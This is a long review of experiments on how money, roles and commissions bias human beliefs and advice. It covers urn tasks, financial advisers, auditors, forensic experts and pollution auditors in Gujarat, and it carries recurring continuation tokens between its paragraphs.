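X and Y are equally likely in this problem. A purple ball suggests urn X if it came from cart A, and urn Y if it came from cart B. Bayes' rule accounts for both possibilities. Of the 43 purple balls, 21 are in an X urn, so the chance of X is 49%. Some people instead settle on the explanation that fits best. Cart B has more purple balls, so they assume the ball came from there and put the chance of X at 7 in 24, or 29%.

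If X pays more, and wanting it to be true doubles the odds a person gives it, the effect is the same as counting every purple ball in urn X twice. Someone who averages over the carts raises their belief in X from 49% to 66%. For someone who settles on one cart, cart A now seems to have 33 purple balls and cart B only 31, so they switch to cart A. Since 28 of those 33 are in urn X, their belief jumps from 29% to 85%. The same motive affects this person much more because it changes which explanation they accept, and they may honestly think they are following the evidence.

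Qiao tested this on 193 students at Purdue University. Each student worked through 27 problems in which both urns paid the same and 27 in which X paid about 13 cents more. In each problem, accurate reporting gave them a better chance of winning a 53-cent prize. Using only their answers to the equal-pay problems, Qiao classified 132 students as mostly averaging over the two carts, 33 as mostly settling on the best-fitting one, and 28 as mostly staying with the starting odds.

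Belief in X rose by 1.7 percentage points overall when X paid more. It rose by 8.4 points among the students who settled on one cart and by 0.5 points among those who averaged, which is too little to distinguish from zero. The size of the difference depends on how Qiao sorts the students. When the sorting allows some groups to make larger errors than others, the best-fit group has 63 students and an effect of 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 points for the averagers.

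Sorting people by their answers may also have exaggerated the difference. In seven of the nine types of problem, the best-fit rule gives a low chance of X. Some students may therefore have been sorted into the best-fit group because they happened to guess low, and they would probably have guessed higher next time whatever X paid. To reduce this risk, Qiao ran another analysis that uses students' answers to other problems to measure how closely they follow each rule.

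Some individual answers are also hard to explain as accidents, though they come from a very small sample of seven students. In the problem above, these students gave answers very close to the best-fit rule when pay was equal. When X paid more, six of them switched to roughly what the other cart implied, and none moved to the Bayesian answer.

Qiao also expected a larger effect when the two carts fitted the ball almost equally well, because a weaker motive could then make people switch. The estimates were in that direction but were not significant. The overall shift of 1.7 points is the more reliable figure because it doesn't depend on sorting students. Even this shift might partly reflect attention, because the extra money was only ever on X, and students may have thought more about X without wanting it to be true.

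### Why the results differ

The table compares the five experiments, using only the responses to hints from Coutts.

| Study | Stake | Evidence | Accuracy payment | Effect of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayraz | Up to £12 | Price chart | Up to £1, £2 or £5 | Farmers' forecasts £452 higher than Bakers' |
| Engelmann and colleagues | Electric shock or loss of money | Patterns that are hard to tell apart | Varied by a factor of up to 200 | Lower accuracy on threatening patterns |
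| Barron | £10 or £0.10 | Stated odds | Based on squared error | None found |
| Coutts | $80 or nothing | Hints of known reliability | $3, $10 or $20 | None found |
| Qiao | About 13 cents extra | Stated odds with two conflicting explanations | Chance of about 53 cents | 1.7 points overall |

The size of the stake doesn't explain why only some experiments found a bias, since Coutts found no effect with $80 at stake and Qiao found one with 13 cents. The size of the accuracy payment doesn't explain it either, because the bias in the wheat experiment persisted when the payment was five times larger.

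Ambiguity is a better candidate. The gap between Farmers and Bakers was £635 on the charts that students felt least sure about and £269 on the others. Engelmann and colleagues found more wishful thinking when patterns were harder to tell apart, across three tasks that varied the difficulty in different ways. The bias seems to depend on room for interpretation rather than uncertainty about the outcome. If one of Barron's participants starts with even odds and sees a blue ball, the right answer is 62.5%. The outcome is still very uncertain, but the odds determine the answer exactly. Qiao's participants also knew all the odds, but they could choose between two explanations, and those who did were the most biased.

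Barron doubts that ambiguity can reconcile the whole literature. When people judge their own intelligence or looks, they have to form their own starting beliefs, which leaves plenty of room for interpretation, yet results on how they respond to good and bad news are mixed. Barron also counts Charness and Dave (2017) among the experiments that found a stronger response to good news, although its participants knew how informative each signal was. Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025), whom Qiao cites, found the opposite of what the ambiguity explanation predicts. Bias in people's beliefs about themselves was strongest when they knew how accurate the feedback was, and it disappeared when the accuracy was ambiguous. Ambiguity therefore explains the experiments on money better than those on self-image.

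Losses may bias people more reliably than gains. That would fit the consistent results of Engelmann and colleagues, and the lack of an effect in Barron's and Coutts's experiments, which offered only gains. But the Farmers, the Bakers and Qiao's students could also only gain, and their beliefs still shifted. A threatened loss may strengthen the bias, but the bias doesn't seem to require one.

The experiments also differed in what they measured. Mayraz measured how high a forecast was, while Barron and Coutts mainly measured how far beliefs moved after news. A stake could affect the first without affecting the second. Suppose it makes someone start at 60% when the evidence supports 50%. In Barron's task, one blue ball should move an unbiased person from 50% to 62.5% and this person from 60% to 71%. This person would respond to every ball exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still be too optimistic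 throughout. A test only for a stronger response to good news would miss this bias.

This could explain why Coutts found optimism in some starting estimates but no effect of stakes on responses to hints. It explains Barron's results less well, because Barron also compared the level of people's beliefs after one ball and found no difference. But Barron's participants were told the starting odds, which left little room for a biased start. The wheat forecasts differ from Barron's task both in how ambiguous the evidence was and in what the researcher measured, so comparing them can't show which difference matters more.

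The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. If Farmers and Bakers were equally biased, each group's forecasts were off by about £226, or 2% of the price range. Qiao's overall shift was 1.7 points, small enough that Coutts could have missed it. Money alone can probably bias a sincere judgment when the evidence leaves room for interpretation, but the average effect in these experiments was small.

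### Comparing money with other motives

Thaler tested whether people believe good news just because it is pleasant. In two experiments, about 1,500 participants answered questions such as what percentage of children with a certain leukaemia survive for five years. Each answer had to be a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess. The message was equally likely to come from a source that is always right or one that is always wrong, and participants estimated the chance that it came from the reliable one.

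Because the guess was the midpoint of what a participant believed, someone using Bayes' rule would give either message a 50% chance of being true. If people trust "higher" more than "lower" when a higher number means that more children survive, the difference is motivated reasoning.

Participants showed no such difference. They rated good news 0.2 points less likely to be true than bad news, and the standard error of 0.7 rules out a bias towards good news of more than about 1.2 points. The same method did find bias on other topics. People rated news that suited their political party 5.3 points more likely to be true than news that didn't. They rated news that they had done better than they expected on a task 8.5 points more likely to be true than news that they had done worse.

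Participants gained nothing if more children survived, so this did not test the effect of money. It does count against the idea that any pleasant conclusion distorts belief. In a separate survey, most people expected all three kinds of good news to make others happier, but they expected biased reasoning only about politics and personal performance. One possible reason is that both involve people's view of themselves, which the welfare of strangers mostly doesn't. A payment affects the person judging, which may be why it can have some effect even when the question is about wheat or urns.

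Taking a side also seems to shift belief more than a small payment does. In Engel and Glöckner's theft case, the role moved each side's estimate of guilt by about 8 points, if both sides were equally biased. The average shift in Qiao's experiment was about a fifth of that, but Qiao's students stood to gain only 13 cents on each problem, while the interns in the theft case had put work into a pleading. A larger payment doesn't necessarily shift belief as much as taking a side does, since Coutts's $80 stake had no detectable effect on how students responded to news. But even $80 is very little compared with a salary or a career.

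## Experiments with advisers paid a commission

The students who forecast wheat prices or guessed between urns could believe what suited them without harming anyone. But advisers on commission owe the client an honest recommendation, even though they earn more for a particular one. Some will knowingly give bad advice for the money, while others may persuade themselves that the advice is good so that they can take the money and still see themselves as honest. Researchers have tried to tell these two groups apart, mostly by varying when advisers learn which recommendation pays more.

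### How a convenient belief protects self-image

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, describe the trade-off with a model that they adapted from the economists Bénabou and Tirole. An adviser recommends the product that pays if

commission > m × r

Here r is the probability the adviser assigns to the other product being better for the client, and m is how bad the adviser would feel about knowingly giving the worse advice, measured in money. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia leave self-image out of the formal model to keep it simple, but m can naturally be read as damage to the adviser's self-image.

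Suppose the commission is $1 and m, the guilt an adviser would feel for recommending the worse product, is $1.50. An adviser who is certain that the other product is better will turn the commission down. If the adviser comes to believe there is only a 50% chance that it is better, the expected guilt falls to 75 cents and the commission is worth taking. An adviser whose m is 50 cents would take the commission either way, so in this model self-deception is useful only to advisers whose guilt would otherwise stop them.

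People can't simply decide to lower r, because they have to believe their own excuse. In the model, advisers sometimes miss a piece of evidence, and sometimes push aside one that threatens their commission. When they later decide what to recommend, they remember no warning sign, but they know they may have pushed one aside. The more often they miss things anyway, the more easily they can put the gap in their memory down to ordinary inattention rather than suspect themselves.

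*Cognitive Flexibility or Moral Commitment?* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, works through an example with illustrative numbers. Advisers who are already thinking about their commission take in 50% of the evidence about the product, and advisers who don't yet know about it take in 70%. A selfish adviser in the first group can suppress up to half of the unwelcome evidence before the gap becomes too suspicious to act on, compared with 21% in the second group. The example shows why an adviser who learns about the commission early might find it easier to believe in the product.

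### Learning about the commission early or late

Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues tested this in *Bribing the Self* (2020). They asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them $1 if they recommended investment A. Some advisers learned about the commission before they looked at the investments. Others learned about it only after they had a chance to weigh the risks and benefits, much as some negotiators in the motorcycle case learned their role only after reading the file. All the advisers knew about the commission before they made a recommendation.

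The researchers also varied how good the other investment, B, was. The table gives the share of advisers who recommended A.

| How B compared with A | Learned about the commission early | Learned about it late |
|---|---|---|
| Neither was clearly better | Over 60% | 33% |
| B was at least as good in every outcome | 53% | 25% |
| B was plainly better | About 30% | About 30% |

Advisers who learned about the commission late were not influenced by it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research. If so, about a third of advisers in the first version would have recommended A without a commission, and learning about it early nearly doubled that share.

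Advisers who were simply lying for the dollar would have done so in either condition, so the gap of almost 30 points suggests self-deception.

The second version's result is more surprising. B was at least as good as A in every outcome, so an adviser couldn't defend A by saying that the client might prefer less risk. More than half of those who learned early still recommended A. They may not have compared the investments carefully enough to notice that B was better, so inattention can apparently make a biased recommendation as easy to justify as a real difference of opinion can.

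When B was plainly better, advisers no longer had this excuse for recommending A, and learning about the commission early made no difference. Few people would recommend a plainly worse investment without being paid to, so many of the 30% who still did so were probably knowingly giving bad advice for the dollar or not paying attention. The late group's figures hardly changed across the three versions. The bias appeared only when the early group could justify recommending A.

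The two groups might also differ because most advisers would knowingly give biased advice for a dollar, but those who learn about the commission late have already formed an opinion and dislike going against it. In that case, the early group need not have deceived itself. The third version counts against this explanation, since advisers who felt free to lie should have kept recommending A when B was plainly better. But they may have felt guiltier about a lie that was sure to hurt the client, so the experiment doesn't rule the explanation out.

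### Advice after the commission ends

A wish for consistency can also preserve biased advice. British regulators banned commissions in response to biased financial advice, but Chen and Gesche (2016) argue in *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* that the ban may not be enough. In their experiment, advisers studied three investments of differing risk and recommended one to a client who knew less. The researchers designed the riskiest so that only people who like risk would want it. Chen and Gesche report in *Persistent bias in advice-giving* that half of the advisers recommended it when it earned them a bonus, compared with 4% of a control group without a bonus.

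Chen and Gesche then removed the bonus. Advisers chose one of the investments for themselves and made a second recommendation, to a different client. In both cases, those who had earlier been offered the bonus picked the risky option up to six times as often as the control group.

Many advisers probably dropped the risky option once it no longer earned them a bonus. If the control group's rate stayed at around 4%, six times that rate is only about a quarter of advisers, down from half while the bonus lasted. Somewhat more than half of the bonus's effect would then have disappeared, and the rest would have persisted among people who no longer had anything to gain.

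Chen and Gesche theorize that advisers persist because they want to see themselves as incorruptible. If they switched to a safer option as soon as the bonus ended, they would be admitting that the bonus had bought their first recommendation, so they stay with the risky one. The advisers' choices for themselves therefore don't prove that they came to believe the risky option was good, but these choices do suggest that some advisers were not just lying to a client for money.

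It is also unclear what would count as a belief about this option. Since the odds were not in dispute, the only question was whether the risk was worth taking. That is partly a matter of taste, so an adviser could change their mind about it without believing anything false.

### Choosing when to see the commission

Saccardo and Serra-Garcia used products whose quality was a matter of fact. Product A was an urn with three $2 balls and two worthless ones, so it paid $1.20 on average. A coin toss decided whether product B was a good urn, with four $2 balls and one worthless ball, or a poor one, with two $2 balls and three worthless ones. Before seeing any evidence, an adviser should value B at $1.20 too.

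The adviser then saw one ball from B. A worthless ball raises the chance that B is the poor urn to 75% and lowers B's expected value to $1.00. A $2 ball raises it to $1.33. The adviser earned a 15-cent commission for recommending one of the two products. If the other product was better given the ball, recommending the one with the commission cost the client between 13 and 20 cents on average.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomized whether each adviser first saw the commission or the ball that served as evidence. Among the 213 advisers whose commission conflicted with the evidence, 79% of those who saw the commission first recommended the product that paid it, compared with 62% of those who saw the ball first. When the commission and the evidence agreed, the figures were 89% and 86%. Conflict was therefore associated with a drop of 10 percentage points among advisers who saw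 the commission first and 24 points among those who saw the ball first. This comparison is rough because only 86 advisers had no conflict.

Most of the advisers who judged first took the commission anyway, so the protection was far from complete. In another experiment, the researchers showed the commission and the ball on the same screen, and advisers behaved much like those who had seen the commission first. Judging first seems to help only when advisers take in the evidence before they know which answer pays.

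The researchers then let thousands of other advisers choose whether to see the ball or the commission first. When the choice was free, 45% of those recruited from a general online pool chose the ball, as did 55% of 712 people who said they worked in finance, insurance or law. When seeing the commission first meant giving up 5 cents, a third of the commission, 41% still chose to do so. In a separate group, 30% gave up the same amount to see the ball first.

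Many advisers seemed to understand that seeing their commission first could bias their advice. Of the professionals who chose to see the ball first, 53% said they wanted to limit bias, compared with 7% of those who chose to see the commission first. In a later task, people who preferred to judge first were also more likely to put off learning their commission until after they had given their advice (55% against about 31%).

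Advisers who ask to see the commission first may be greedier, in which case the order wouldn't matter. To separate the effect of the order from that of greed, the researchers gave each adviser the preferred order only 75% of the time. The table shows how often advisers from the online pool who had a free choice of order recommended the product that paid a commission against the evidence.

| Preference | Saw the commission first | Saw the ball first |
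|---|---|---|
| Commission first | 81% | 71% |
| Ball first | 68% | 57% |

Both explanations are partly right. Among advisers with the same preference, seeing the commission first made them 10 or 11 percentage points more likely to recommend the product that paid it. Among advisers who saw the information in the same order, those who had wanted to see the commission first were 13 or 14 points more likely to recommend that product. In a field study that compared only advisers who got their preferred order, researchers would find a gap of 24 points and couldn't determine how much of it was a selection effect.

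The 10-point drop among people who wanted to see the commission first is hard to explain if they had all planned to take the money regardless of the evidence. Seeing the ball first evidently made some of them more honest. Philosophers have argued that people who set out to deceive themselves will fail because they know what they are doing. These advisers asked to see the commission first, which favours self-deception, and their advice was more biased when they did.

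Some advisers who chose to see the commission first were not planning ahead. When the researchers cut the commission to 1 cent, 13% of advisers still gave up 5 cents to see it first, which makes no financial sense. Curiosity or carelessness probably explains those choices, and may explain some of the choices made when the commission was larger. In a further experiment, third parties chose the order for an adviser without seeing the commission or the ball themselves, so they had no reason to prefer either order out of curiosity. When they earned money if the adviser recommended the product that paid the commission, 58% had the adviser see the commission first, compared with 44% when they earned money if the adviser chose what was best for the client.

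### How far beliefs about the product moved

After making a recommendation, each adviser estimated the chance that B was the poor urn, and earned another 15 cents if they named the right ten-point range. The client never saw this estimate.

All the advisers reacted too little to the evidence from the ball, but they reacted least when it conflicted with their commission. Among those who got their preferred order, evidence that favored the commission had 38% of the effect on belief that Bayes' rule requires, and evidence that conflicted with it had 31%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018).

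In percentage points, however, the difference is small. An adviser who has seen a worthless ball should put the chance that B is the poor urn at 75%. According to the more detailed estimates in the earlier version of the paper, the typical answer was about 58% when the commission was for A and 56% when it was for B. The order in which advisers saw the commission and the ball made a difference of similar size. When the ball conflicted with their commission, advisers who chose to see the commission first and got to do so ended at about 55%, compared with 57% for those who chose and got the ball first. Seeing the commission first also weakened advisers' response to evidence that suited them, so part of its effect is distraction. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia describe as suggestive but weak the evidence that advisers who chose and got the commission first suppressed more of the unwelcome signals.

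An adviser who believes 56% rather than 75% will think that recommending B costs the client about 5 cents on average, when it costs 20. This makes the commission much easier to accept. But most of the error comes from a general tendency to underreact. Advisers who were paid to recommend A, and so had no reason to play down a worthless ball, put the cost at only about 7 cents.

A 2-point shift in belief probably can't account for all of the differences in what advisers recommended, which ranged from 10 points to more than 20. The advisers may have distorted a belief the researchers didn't measure, such as how wrong it is to favour one's own commission. Many may also have known that their advice was bad. Even the 2-point shift may have arisen only after they decided what to recommend, because they gave their estimates afterwards and may have been justifying the decision to themselves.

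### Larger commissions and repeated advice

Most of these advisers earned 50 cents or $1 for a task that took five to seven minutes, plus a commission of 15 cents. An adviser loses little by giving up such a sum to be honest, or by answering carelessly. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia therefore raised the commission to $1.50 for 275 advisers and to $15 for another 110, and raised the client's possible winnings to $20. The effect of the order of information on advice did not differ significantly at these higher stakes. However, a group of 110 is too small to rule out a substantial change, and the researchers leave open whether the results apply to experts with much more to gain.

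Larger commissions might make self-deception less common. When the researchers doubled the commission from 15 to 30 cents, the share of advisers who would pay to see the commission first rose only from 41% to 44%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In their model, a large enough commission outweighs any adviser's guilt, so advisers take it without needing an excuse. If that is right, larger stakes could make advice worse while making advisers' beliefs about the product more accurate.

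Advisers in these experiments also gave advice only once or twice, whereas a real adviser may sell the same fund for years. Experience might teach advisers to notice their own bias, but it would also teach them which products earn them commissions, so they could no longer judge those products without that knowledge.

Lai, Wang and Yang (2026) will study repetition directly in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, a registered plan for a replication with the same title as Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's original paper. They intend to recruit at least 300 people for a laboratory experiment in which advisers will give advice over 40 rounds and learn the outcome after each one. To create more conflicts of interest, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia always attached the commission to the worse product, without telling the advisers. Over many rounds, advisers could work this out and treat the commission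 as a warning, so in the new experiment the commission will be unrelated to product quality.

The replication is due to finish in February 2027. Lai and colleagues calculate that they will have enough participants to test whether seeing the commission first biases advice, but probably too few to confirm the results on which order advisers prefer.

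## Auditors and forensic experts assigned to a client

The advisers in these experiments spent a few minutes on a stranger's choice for a commission of $15 at most, whereas an auditor may check the same company's accounts for years, for a fee the company pays. US law has required publicly traded companies to submit their financial reports to outside auditors since the 1930s, when Congress wanted to restore confidence in markets after the 1929 crash. Investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion, but the company's managers choose the auditor and can replace one they dislike, which makes auditing the standard example of a conflict of interest. In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued from psychological research that even auditors of high integrity can't judge impartially under this arrangement.

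*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes several ties between auditors and their clients beyond the audit fee. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. Auditors often leave to work for companies they have audited. Accounting firms also sell consulting and other services, often to the companies they audit, and by 1999 such services brought the major firms 70% of their profits. Losing one client may end the career of the partner in charge of it, even when the firm is large enough to survive the loss. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, proposed to ban many of these services. After heavy lobbying, it instead required companies to disclose the fees, which did not prevent the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom soon afterwards.

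### Moral seduction

Moore and colleagues think that few auditors set out to deceive. According to their moral seduction theory, the pressures to please a client build up so gradually that most professionals don't notice how far their judgment has shifted. An auditor who hopes to agree with the client examines awkward facts more critically than convenient ones. The auditor also only has to accept or reject figures that someone else has proposed, and people go along with a biased proposal more readily than they make one. Because the auditor must justify the decision to a client whose wishes are obvious, reasons for agreeing come to mind first.

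Their example covers four years. In the first, an auditor allows an accounting practice that barely complies with the rules. In the second, the client slightly breaks them, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's decision was a mistake. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, the auditor and the client are working together to hide what they did. The auditor may be sincere at first but can't be by the end, so the theory covers both biased belief and the lying that can grow out of it.

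The difference matters for policy because the threat of prison can deter an auditor from lying but can't correct a bias the auditor hasn't noticed. Moore and colleagues add that legal penalties are distant and uncertain, whereas the loss of a client is immediate, and that people who face a certain loss tend to gamble on avoiding it. This argument applies equally to an auditor who knows the accounts are wrong, so if penalties fail to deter bad audits, that alone doesn't show that the auditors were sincere.

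Outsiders have trouble telling deliberate bias from unconscious bias. At hearings in 2000, SEC commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate bias, and the industry answered that nobody had found a single audit tainted by consulting work. Moore and colleagues object that an auditor with an unconscious bias would never write such a memo. That is true, but an unbiased auditor wouldn't write one either, so the lack of a memo doesn't show whether an auditor was unconsciously biased. The same problem applies to testimony. An accountants' representative told the SEC that year, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being," which an unbiased auditor, a self-deceived one or a liar could have said.

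### Working auditors and doubtful accounts

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested these ideas. The first involved 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later asked for their answers to be excluded. Each auditor read five cases in which a company had stretched the accounting rules. In one, a company pays $200 million for a failing football team whose debts exceed its assets by $12 million. The company records the $212 million difference as goodwill, an asset that represents the value of a business beyond its separate parts, although some of the company's board members doubt that the team will ever earn anything.

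Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor considering putting money into it. Those working for the company accepted its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor (p = 0.037). Over five cases, that is a difference of less than half a case per auditor.

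The auditors also gave their own figures for each case. Those working for the company gave somewhat more favourable ones, but Moore and colleagues treat the difference as not statistically significant. The paper reports a p-value of 0.081, but its test statistic of 4.07 corresponds to 0.046. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a p-value of about 0.07, so their conclusion is probably right.

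No real client existed and nobody's pay depended on the answers, so money can't directly explain the gap in approvals. The auditors may also have been unusually careful, because they had all recently joined from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias".

However, two auditors could take the same view of the football team and still apply different thresholds, so the gap need not reflect different beliefs about the accounts. An external auditor decides whether a practice is permissible, whereas someone advising an investor has good reason to be stricter, because the investor loses money if the accounts are too optimistic.

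The experiment also tested moral seduction theory's claim that people find it easier to go along with someone else's biased figures than to produce biased figures of their own. If so, auditors who worked out their own figures first should have shown less bias, but the order of the questions made no detectable difference.

### Valuing a company for a buyer or a seller

A real client both pays an auditor and places the auditor on one side. To separate these two influences, Moore and colleagues recruited ordinary volunteers through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. In the second experiment, 112 people took part in groups of four. One played the buyer of a company called E-Settle, another played the seller, and each had an agent. All four read the same information. The buyer and seller each wrote down a value for the company, their agents endorsed the figure or suggested changes, and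 the buyer and seller then negotiated a price.

The experimenter also asked each agent for a private, impartial estimate of what the company was really worth. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent whose private estimate was within $3 million of theirs earned an extra $3.

The sellers' agents gave an average valuation of $17.6 million, and the buyers' agents gave $9.8 million. Both averages were too far from the professors' valuation to qualify for the bonus. Since the agents reported privately and were paid for accuracy, their bias looks sincere.

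Moore and colleagues also varied how they paid the agents. Some received a flat $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every $1 million by which the price moved in their client's favour. The rest received $3 plus up to $10 in "future business", with the amount decided afterwards by their client. This last arrangement resembles an auditor's position. The gap between the two sides' private valuations did not differ significantly across the three arrangements. Moore and colleagues conclude that accountability to a client influenced the agents' private beliefs more than money did.

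That conclusion is stronger than the data support. With only 56 agents, each combination of side and pay had nine or ten people, and their valuations varied widely. Judging by the published standard deviations, even if performance pay had doubled the gap between the two sides, there was about an even chance that the result would not be significant. The experiment shows that being assigned to a side can bias people without performance pay, but it provides little evidence about how much performance pay adds.

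Pay may have affected what the agents told their clients. Only 17% of the agents hoping for future business endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the others. When agents suggested changes, they mostly urged their client to be more demanding. But the evidence that pay had an effect is weaker than the paper suggests, because the printed chi-square statistic corresponds to a p-value of 0.09, not one below 0.05.

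The agents knew that their role had influenced them, but not how much. Sellers' agents estimated that it had raised their valuation by $0.9 million, and buyers' agents that it had lowered theirs by $0.1 million. Together, these estimates accounted for about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two sides. (The paper reports that the sellers' agents were $2.9 million above the professors, but the printed averages give $3.6 million.) Agents could also double their bonus by betting correctly that their figure was within $1.5 million of the professors'. Those who were close were no more likely to bet than those who were far off.

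The private valuations might reflect something other than a biased reading of the company's prospects. Each agent had seen their own client's figure, which an unbiased person could reasonably treat as information, but the difference between the sides remained significant when the researchers accounted for those figures. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may also have wanted to stay consistent with the partisan advice they had just given. They reply that public statements often change private beliefs, and that working professionals would feel this pressure even more. If so, the agents' bias began with their advocacy but was sincere by the time they reported their private valuations.

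### Getting to know the client

The third experiment, with another 112 people, kept every agent's pay at a flat $9 and varied how close agents were to their clients. Some agents never met the client. Others sat next to the client but only exchanged paperwork. A third group first chatted with the client for a few minutes about topics like home towns and hobbies.

Sellers' agents privately valued the company at $16.5 million and buyers' agents at $11.3 million, although none of them could earn anything by favouring their client. How well they knew the client made no significant difference to the gap. When agents had never met their client, their valuations favoured the client by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for all the other agents, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). A few minutes of small talk is also a poor substitute for years of working together,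 so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of close relationships.

This time, the buyers and sellers also gave private valuations and were paid for accuracy. In the paper's text, these valuations averaged $18.4 million for sellers and $11.0 million for buyers. A table in the paper lists almost the same two numbers as public valuations, but the text puts the public valuations at $18.2 million and $12.6 million, so either the table or the text must be mislabelled. On either set of numbers, people bargaining for themselves were at least as biased as their agents.

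### Forensic psychologists who thought they had a side

Many US states can keep some sex offenders in custody after their sentences end, and courts ask psychologists and psychiatrists how dangerous these offenders are. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports that in 23 such trials in Texas, prosecution experts gave offenders much higher psychopathy scores than defence experts did.

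The lawyers' choice of experts could explain this gap, and experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists and found that stronger opponents of the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence in capital cases.

Murrie and colleagues removed both kinds of selection in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), the deception experiment with 108 forensic experts. They offered free training in two standard assessment tools to experts who agreed to return and score case files for pay. When the experts came back a few weeks later, each spent about 15 minutes with a lawyer who claimed to work for either the prosecution or the defence and made slanted but realistic remarks. When he claimed to work for the defence, for example, he stressed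 that not every sex offender is likely to reoffend. The experts earned $400 on either side, but the lawyer also hinted at future paid work, the Association for Psychological Science reports. Only four experts guessed that the case was not real, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*.

With the first tool, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the expert judges how far an offender shows various psychopathic traits. The second, the Static-99R, is more standardised and leaves less to the expert's judgment. On the PCL-R, experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the same offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. A score of 30 or more is usually taken as a sign that an offender is dangerous.

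Researchers often express such gaps as d, which measures them against how much individual scores vary:

d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation within the groups

According to Short, d ranged from 0.55 to 0.85 on the PCL-R, and from 0.14 to 0.42 on the Static-99R, where the differences were not statistically significant. A d of zero means that the two sides' average scores are equal. At a d of 0.85, if scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert scores an offender higher than 80% of defence experts would. If one expert were drawn at random from each side, the prosecution's would give the higher score 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the experts were impartial. The side mattered more where the experts had more room for interpretation, as in the experiments on wishful thinking.

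Murrie and colleagues also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Pacific Standard reports that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs, but that benchmark makes the allegiance effect look larger than it was, because experts on the same side also disagreed a great deal. A three-point average gap and a d of 0.7 imply a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. With that much spread, about 16% of pairs would show such a gap even if the two sides had the same average.

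The experiment shows that being assigned to a side changes what experts report, but it is weaker evidence about what they believe. The experts expected the lawyer to receive their scores, nobody paid them for accuracy, and they had reason to hope that a helpful score would bring more work. Their comments afterwards suggest that few had knowingly lied. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that the experts accepted that allegiance exists but often had a "blind spot" about their own. Older experts thought younger ones were the most vulnerable, while newcomers thought experienced experts were. But an expert who had knowingly skewed a score would have an obvious motive to say the same.

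Later experiments have found smaller or less consistent effects. McAuliff and Arter (2016) asked 100 specialists in child testimony to review a police interview with a five-year-old on behalf of a randomly chosen side. Palo Alto University reprinted their abstract under the title *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed*, which reverses the main finding. The experts' planned testimony favoured their own side only when the interview had no glaring faults. Even then, their side had no significant effect on their judgments of the child's accuracy or the interview's quality. They chose what to emphasise to suit their client, but apparently reached much the same conclusions whichever side they were on.

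Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar split in Germany. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students for an opinion on an abuse allegation, telling each that the request came from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. The three groups' ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly (p = 0.06). But those working for the defence listed more points against the allegation among the evidence that had most influenced them than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did. The study had fewer participants than originally planned, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on the ratings.

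Otzipka and Volbert also had half the participants score each piece of evidence against several competing explanations before reaching a conclusion. This didn't significantly reduce the bias in what they emphasised. In the negotiation experiments, by contrast, having participants list the weaknesses in their own case sharply reduced the gap in predictions.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) could check auditors' reports against independent measurements. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that might pollute heavily must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. As in financial audits of companies, the factory chooses and pays the auditor.

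The researchers sent independent engineers to measure the same pollutants at the same places as the auditors, usually within a couple of weeks. Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples would have cost roughly 40,000 at a typical plant.

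This looks like fabrication rather than biased belief. Someone who sincerely misjudges pollution has no reason to arrive so often at a figure just under a legal limit, and auditors who charge less than the cost of measuring probably aren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues changed the system for two years in about half of the study's 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

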